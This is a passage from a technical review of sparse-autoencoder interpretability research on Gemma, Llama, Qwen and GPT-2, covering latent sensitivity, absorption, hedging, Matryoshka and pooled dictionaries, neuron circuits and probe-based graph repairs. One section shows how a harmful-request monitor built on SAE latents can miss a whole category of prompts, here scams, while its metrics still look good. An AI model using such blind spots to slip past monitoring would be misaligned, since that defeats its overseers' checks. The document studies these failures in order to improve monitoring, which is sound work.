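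They applied this to SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. At a given size, SAEs with more active latents per token had higher sensitivity, which is consistent with the recall results of Chanin and colleagues.

A latent with a clear label can still have low sensitivity. In one of the million-latent SAEs, 1,347 of the tested latents had labels that predicted their activity well. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

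The new texts might have been poor imitations, so people compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. Most of the failures to activate were therefore due to the latents rather than the texts.

These averages may be too favourable, because Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This excluded 79% of latents in the million-latent SAEs.

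The test also checks a latent only on the kind of text on which it already fires, so a latent can have high sensitivity and still never fire on one part of a concept. For example, the "living room" latent could score well on new English sentences and still be useless in French.

### A missing tenth

Suppose a monitor flags a prompt whenever a latent labelled "harmful request" fires. Of 1,000 harmful prompts, 100 ask for help with scams. If a more specific "scam" latent has absorbed these 100 cases, the general latent fires only on the other 900, and the monitor misses all the scam prompts.

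| Monitor | Other harmful prompts caught | Scam prompts caught | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General latent only | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| General or scam latent | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 100% |

A random test set of 200 harmful prompts would contain about 20 scams, so the monitor would catch about 180 prompts. That 90% recall looks respectable, but you can't tell from it that all the misses are scams. If the general latent never fires on harmless prompts, the AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which also looks good. The 0.5 is there because the missed prompts tie with the harmless ones, and a tie counts as half. Despite these scores, the monitor would never flag someone who only asks for help with scams.

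Adding the scam latent recovers all 100 cases, but the usual ways of choosing latents may miss it. Suppose every latent fires at strength 1. The general latent's average activation differs by 0.9 between harmful and harmless prompts, while the scam latent's differs by only 0.1. A latent for commands that fires on 60% of harmful prompts and 40% of harmless ones differs by 0.2, so ranking by this difference places it above the scam latent, even though it is a much worse guide to harm.

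A search that adds whichever latent most improves F1 would do better. Adding the scam latent raises F1 from 0.947 to 1, and this gain of 0.053 exceeds the threshold of 0.03 that Chanin and colleagues use. But if scams were only 2% of the harmful prompts, the gain would be 0.01 and the search would stop before adding the latent. If the training set contained no scams, no method that relies on its labels could find the scam latent. Someone would have to suspect that scams were missing, try scam prompts and see which latents fire.

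A linear probe might detect the scams even if its training set contained none. The model's activation on a scam prompt still includes the general direction for harmful requests, so a probe that has learned this direction responds to the prompt. Absorption could therefore make a latent-based probe perform well on familiar prompts and worse on new kinds of harm, as in the DeepMind results.

If the scam latent also fires on harmless texts, such as a bank's warning to its customers, adding it will cause false alarms, so anyone who adds it must know what else it fires on.

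### A repair that barely changed the probes

If distorted latents were the main problem, repairing them should help the probes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports such a repair for one kind of distortion. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates, usually on a few tokens. They can make almost all the variation in a model's activations lie along a single direction.

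This can hide a large loss of information. If s is the share of the variance along the dominant direction, and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share overall ≈ (1 − s) × unexplained share in all other directions

In GPT-2, s is about 0.97. An SAE that fails to explain 14% of the variance in the other directions therefore leaves only 0.03 × 0.14 = 0.4% unexplained overall. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B appeared to explain 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

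TopK SAEs also use many latents to represent this direction. In three of the models, the SAE used about 63 of the 64 latents active on a token with massive activations to reconstruct it. SAEs trained from different seeds used different latents for this, and removing one of these latents could badly damage the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in an SAE trained from another seed.

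To fix the problem, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared with another seed rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The reconstruction error in the other directions also fell, by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

They then tested probes with 20 latents on four tasks involving review sentiment, news topics and emotions in short texts. In all eight models, the repair changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the gain was 0.38 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

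So for these tasks, unstable latents and the loss of the information that the repair recovered don't seem to have reduced the probes' accuracy much. But the repair may have fixed latents that the probes didn't need. Linear probes on raw activations were about equally accurate with and without the dominant direction, and the latents that rebuilt it were about 1% of those in use. The repair wasn't aimed at absorption, and the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, so we can't conclude much from this result about why DeepMind's probes did worse on unfamiliar prompts.

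### Too few latents or the wrong ones

Delisle and Tan also varied the number of latents in each probe. The table shows the probes' average accuracy, in per cent, with the unrepaired SAEs, alongside that of a linear probe on raw activations.

| Model | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.2 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 86.0 |
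| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 |

Going from 20 latents to 100 closed between two fifths and four fifths of the remaining gap. The dictionary therefore contained much of what the smaller probes lacked, spread over more latents. We would expect this if the concepts are complicated, but also if the model represents each concept simply and the dictionary has split it up, so we can't tell which is true from the number of latents.

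A good probe score also doesn't show that the latents are sound. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave important parts of SAEs random values and froze them during training. Probes on a few latents from these SAEs still did well. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept's examples by chance, and using the training labels to choose latents will select them. These matches may not hold on unfamiliar texts, which is another reason a probe can do well at first and fail later.

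Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether latent-based probes fell short because of spurious cues. They chose three tasks on which these probes did badly with shifted texts, and for each task took the eight latents that best separated the classes. One language model described the latents and another ranked them by relevance. In the "living room" task, for example, it ranked a latent for scientific equipment last.

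Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC on shifted texts by 0.024 in the "living room" task and by 0.052 in a task about whether a sentence answers a question. In the third task, recognising politicians, the AUROC changed by 0.077. The paper reports this as an increase, but that is probably a misprint for a decrease, since the researchers conclude that the task needs all eight latents.

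These gains are small compared with the 0.35 that the "living room" latent lost on French sentences, so the researchers conclude that spurious cues weren't the main reason. For this task, the best available explanation is that the latent covers only part of its concept. Spurious cues may also explain little of the DeepMind result, because Smith and colleagues had removed the ones they found before comparing the probes.

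### Would a perfect dictionary have won?

Smith and colleagues think that several of their explanations probably apply at once, and that their data doesn't support a clear conclusion. Better training might fix distorted or missing latents, but if harmful intent isn't a simple combination of the model's concepts, the problem with using SAEs to detect it is more basic. They have also become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar texts.

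Sam Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, made this point in the replies to their post, arguing that probes with few latents don't test whether a dictionary is accurate or complete. Even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a sparse probe on its latents might generalise no better than a linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and the negative result counts against that idea more than against SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues concede something similar about their own results.

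One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the probing result was only part of the reason for losing confidence in SAEs. Other attempted uses had failed too, and absorption, missing latents and low sensitivity were already known problems. The researcher would have been content with latent-based probes that came close to the linear probe, but thought the gap showed that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. This could be because the SAEs are poor or because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts.

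The objection seems right that the linear probe's success doesn't prove the dictionary should have had a latent for harmful intent. A linear probe learns its direction from the labels, so it can do well whether or not the model treats harmful intent as a single concept. But this matters less to someone who needs a monitor, because the latent-based probe is worse in either case.

Marks would accept a different test, in which people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar pruning experiment, but language models chose the latents, and pruning helped only modestly. Another commenter in the thread with Marks suggested predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of a label that people gave the prompt. This would be a fairer test of a dictionary that had captured the model's own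 concept of harm, even if that concept differed slightly from the dataset's.

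## Which repairs recover lost edges, and what do they cost?

Several repairs reduce absorption, splitting or seed instability, but researchers have mostly tested them on dictionaries, not circuit graphs. A lower absorption rate means a general latent fires on more of the cases it should. That reduces one cause of missing edges but doesn't show that the right edges have come back.

### Nested dictionaries

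An ordinary SAE loses nothing when a general latent goes silent, as long as another latent writes its direction. The Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, changes this. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few thousand to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. A larger group that contains these latents must do the same, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The main part of the training loss adds up the errors of all the groups:

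loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

Suppose the inner group contains the general latent for "starts with S" but not the specific latent for "short", and the activation on "short" is again p + c. If the general latent fires, the inner group leaves only c unexplained, for a squared error of 1. If absorption stops it from firing, the error is 2. With an L1 penalty of weight λ on both the inner group and the whole dictionary, absorption reduces the penalty by 2λ but adds 1 to the inner group's error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above 0.5. In an ordinary SAE, absorption lowers the loss for any positive λ.

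Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested groups. With an average of 40 active latents per token, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE that used the same rule for choosing active latents. It also reduced splitting, using an average of one latent per first letter instead of three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that didn't fire on "Lily". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words without such gaps, alongside separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

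The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the ordinary SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. In a circuit graph, the lost 2 percentage points would go to the error nodes. The loss may have little effect on the model's predictions, which were about equally good with either SAE's reconstruction when more latents were active.

All of these scores measure the dictionary, and the main experiments didn't test circuit edges. They also used SAEs, not the transcoders that attribution graphs are usually built from. If the general latent fires on "short" and reads only p, the edge formula restores the path from the letter to the output. But a low absorption rate doesn't guarantee that the latent reads only p, and there is a reason to doubt that it does.

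### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

The inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect small dictionaries, so they are prone to a fault described in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). When a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated concepts separately, the latent for one concept includes part of the other's direction, because reconstructing both badly gives a smaller error than reconstructing one well and ignoring the other.

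Suppose one latent must cover all words that start with S. Of these words, 80% have the activation p and 20% have p + c. If the latent fires at 1 and writes p + hc, its average squared error is

0.8h² + 0.2(1 − h)²

A pure latent (h = 0) has an error of 0.2, and the error is smallest at h = 0.2, where it is 0.16. If the encoder can also read some of c, the best ratio of c to p rises to about 0.24. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on artificial data with these proportions, and the latent mixed in about a quarter as much c as p. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because a latent that includes some of c fires no more often than a pure one.

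Hedging should create weak spurious edges under the edge formula. On "sand", the example's "starts with S" latent writes p + 0.2c, although the model's activation contains no c. Any later node that reads c then has an edge of 0.2 from this latent, and the error node contributes −0.2 to cancel it. If the encoder also reads c, the word source gets a spurious edge to the general latent on "short".

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary gets wider, and hedging gets worse as it gets narrower, so we can't avoid both by choosing the right width. Any correlation between two concepts can cause hedging, whereas absorption requires one concept to imply the other. If two concepts tend to exclude each other, hedging gives the latent for one a negative component of the other.

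To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and trained it further. If an old latent's decoder direction included part of a concept that now has its own latent, the further training should remove that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536. In a similar experiment with a single new latent, the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking to style sheets.

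The smallest group in Bussmann and colleagues' SAE had 2,048 latents, within the range where hedging was worst. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

They also propose balancing absorption and hedging by giving each nested group its own weight in the loss. Absorption gives the general latent's encoder a negative amount of c and hedging gives it a positive amount, so the two cancel in the right proportions. In a toy model with one general concept and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave almost perfect latents. When the specific concepts had different frequencies, no single weight suited all three, and the general latent still contained a little of the most common concept and was partly absorbed by the rarest.

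On Gemma-2-2B, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked well, so that the smallest of five counted about a third as much as the whole dictionary. This improved probing with a single latent, reduced splitting and kept absorption low. However, one test of removing unwanted concepts favoured heavier inner groups, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons latents do worse than methods trained with labels, but they didn't measure how much of the gap it explains, and they didn't test edges.

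### Pooling latents from several seeds

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same latents will reappear in another training run. Gerasimov and colleagues addressed this instability across seeds directly by building one dictionary from several.

One repair pools latents from several SAEs, adding them one at a time and skipping any whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a latent already in the pool. It then estimates how often each pooled latent reappears across the source SAEs and builds a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappear most often. The new SAE trains on about 2 million tokens, compared with a billion for each source SAE.

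With only a modest number of source SAEs, the new dictionary had few unstable latents and explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary SAE. By contrast, a dictionary built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same short training. Giving more weight in the training loss to directions in which activations vary little also reduced instability, but it made reconstruction much worse.

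The pooled dictionary's other scores were mixed. The score for probing with one latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and the score for how well labels predict a latent's activity rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Scores on two tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts fell slightly, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

The main drawback is having to train several dictionaries to get one, which would take a lot of compute for a transcoder with tens of millions of latents. The brief training at the end also undoes some of the gain. In one run, all the chosen latents had reappearance rates of roughly 0.3 or more before this final training, and some had lower rates afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

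They didn't draw graphs from the pooled dictionary. More reproducible latents should make it easier to compare graphs from different training runs, but the selection favors latents that reappear, whether or not they are right, so the pool will keep any absorbing latent that every seed learns. Pooling also doesn't help with latents near the activation cutoff, which Li's margin graph was meant to address.

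### Tracing neurons instead of latents

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the MLP's own neurons as nodes instead of dictionary features, so nothing needs training and the MLPs have no reconstruction error. The usual objection to neuron circuits is that they are far too large, as they were in Marks and colleagues' comparison on subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues made two changes that greatly reduce their size.

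One change is to count different numbers in an MLP as its neurons. An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix (two in newer models), applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a final matrix to get its output. The researchers say earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the output as neurons. They instead used the numbers just before the final matrix. The nonlinear function acts on each of these numbers separately, which encourages the model to keep different information in different neurons. This pressure doesn't apply to the output coordinates. On Llama 3.1 8B, the change made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents.

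Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with their other change, which replaced Marks and colleagues' averaged gradients with a method called RelP. Those gradients take ten backward passes through the model and can be noisy in deep models, whereas RelP needs only one pass. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on the prompt. Llama's nonlinear function, for example, multiplies a number x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28 the factor is 0.22 and the output is −0.28, but the function is flat there, so the ordinary gradient is about zero and the input appears to have no influence. RelP uses 0.22 as the slope, which gives −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, the whole output. Where the model multiplies two activations together, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting their joint effect twice.

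With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over four kinds of agreement sentence. The paper's summary gives a rougher figure of 100 neurons to control the behaviour. RelP also slightly improved circuits of MLP-output latents, but not circuits of residual-stream latents. Dictionaries therefore seemed better partly because of which neurons researchers had compared them with and partly because of the scoring method.

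Arora and colleagues tested edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. They removed the weakest edges according to each of three scoring methods and measured how much of the behaviour survived. The best method, a version of RelP that counts only direct effects, reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. This shows that RelP ranks edges between neurons better than averaged gradients do, but the test included no latents, so it doesn't show that neurons recover edges that a dictionary loses.

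A graph with 100,000 edges is too large to read, and neurons are harder to interpret than latents. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which makes the graph easy to follow but omits the other 234. They sorted the 23 into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name other states' capitals. But one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in "say Austin" responds to words ending in "un".

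The researchers concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways of grouping and describing neurons, which *ADAG* was meant to supply. So this repair removes the distortions a dictionary adds, but it makes the reader rely more on supernodes and their labels.

### Learning which latents to keep

Researchers can also keep the dictionary and change how they select its latents. Applying a threshold to each latent separately can leave a node without a route to the output. Suppose latent A has an effect of 0.12 that passes equally through latents B and C, so B and C have effects of 0.06 each. A threshold of 0.10 keeps A but discards B and C, so A can no longer affect the output in the circuit. Splitting makes this more likely, because B and C may be two pieces of one concept.

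*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report posted on a forum, replaces the threshold with a learned mask that has one switch for each latent at each position in the prompt. During training, the switches can take values between on and off, and a penalty gradually pushes the unneeded ones to off. Training aims to make the circuit's preference for the right answer match the whole model's. Because the switches are trained together, the mask can reflect that A is useless without B or C.

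The researchers used only four SAEs, placed in the residual stream about ten layers apart, and left out the error nodes. They argue that including error nodes favors worse dictionaries, because a worse SAE leaves more information in its error and the circuit then needs fewer latents to reach the same faithfulness.

On every task tested, the mask gave higher faithfulness than averaged gradients with the same number of latents. The gap was small for subject-verb agreement and large for a Python task in which the model must predict the result of looking up a name in a dictionary of names and ages. On the Python task, averaged gradients never recovered more than half of the model's performance. One learned circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents, on a task the report's summary doesn't name. Completeness was about equal for the two methods, though averaged gradients sometimes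 did slightly better.

The lookup circuit also led to a successful prediction. It relied on latents that detect repeated tokens, apparently to decide whether a name was in the dictionary, which suggested that a repeated name could fool the model even if it wasn't a key. To test this, the researchers swapped the names and ages, so that "Ethan" appeared only as a value. Looking up "Ethan" should then produce an error message, but the model assigned a probability of only 7.8% to the error and 66% to the start of a number. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score because it tests the whole model on a new kind of prompt.

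When a reader of the post asked where the edges in the diagrams came from, the researchers replied that their method selects only latents and that the arrows just indicate the direction of attention. The study therefore can't show that learned masks recover edges, though they may keep nodes that a threshold would discard. The researchers list edges as future work.

Another reader, playing the role of a critical reviewer, objected that other researchers had already used learned masks to find circuits, and that the post didn't compare its four widely spaced SAEs with SAEs at every layer. A single SAE at the last layer could reproduce the output almost perfectly but show almost nothing about how the model computed it. The researchers agreed that their circuits can miss where and how something is computed. The critic later withdrew part of the criticism and called scaling the method to a large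 model a notable achievement.

A third objection, which matters most for split concepts, is that penalties of this kind tend to keep one of a group of closely related variables and drop the others. If six latents share a concept, the mask might keep only one, and the graph would look simpler than the mechanism is. Another reader found a bug in the code for the average activations, which replace the latents that the mask switches off. Nobody in the discussion established how much the bug affected the results.

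### A linear probe as a node

None of these repairs guarantees that a particular concept will appear in a graph, but someone who has a linear probe for the concept could add the probe to the graph directly. This is possible because the edge formula represents a target node only by a vector. In the graphs of Hanna and Ameisen, this vector is a latent's encoder direction or the direction that raises the probability of an output token. The probe's direction w could replace that vector. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) combines circuit tracing and linear probes in a similar framework, using a cross-layer transcoder. The proposal below for repairing absorption comes from the edge formula, not from an experiment.

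In the earlier example, the letter source writes p, the word source writes c, and the output reads only p. On "short", the general latent is inactive, and the specific latent fires at 1 and writes p + c. If the probe has found the right direction, then w = p. As a target, it receives p · p = 1 from the letter source and c · p = 0 from the word source, so the graph now correctly shows that the letter source produced the concept.

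To give the probe outgoing edges as well, we need to avoid counting p twice, since the specific latent already writes it. We can divide the activation into the part along w and the rest:

x = (w · x)w + [x − (w · x)w]

where w has length 1. The probe node writes the first part, which is p. We then remove the w component from every latent's decoder direction (and from the error), which leaves the specific latent writing only c.

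| Edge on "short" | Absorbing dictionary | With the probe node |
|---|---|---|
| Letter source → probe | no node | 1 |
| Word source → probe | no node | 0 |
| Word source → specific latent | 1 | 1 |
| Probe → output | no node | 1 |
| Specific latent → output | 1 | 0 |
| Total input to the output | 1 | 1 |

The repair restores the missing path and removes the spurious edge without retraining the dictionary. The experiment on "short" in Gemma-2-2B gives some support for the second step, because removing the probe direction from the absorbing latent's decoder left that latent with no significant effect on the spelling.

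The result depends on the probe. If the probe has learned a mixture of the two concepts, w = (p + 0.5c)/1.12, the letter source's edge to it falls to 0.89 and the word source gets a spurious edge of 0.45. Such a mixture can easily arise by accident, for example from training the probe on too few different words. Two probes whose directions aren't perpendicular would also overlap, so the graph would need a rule for dividing the overlap between them.

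If the probe detects information that the model doesn't use, its incoming edges will correctly describe where the information comes from, but its label might suggest a role it doesn't have. To check the outgoing edge, researchers could remove the w component from the model's own activation and run the later layers. In the example, this leaves c, and the output falls from 1 to 0, as the graph predicts.

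The method needs labelled examples, and it only helps with concepts that people think to look for. Someone tracing a spelling task would probably think to look for the first letter. But in the monitoring example, where a "scam" latent absorbed part of "harmful request", the person tracing the circuit would need a probe for harmful requests that also works on scams.
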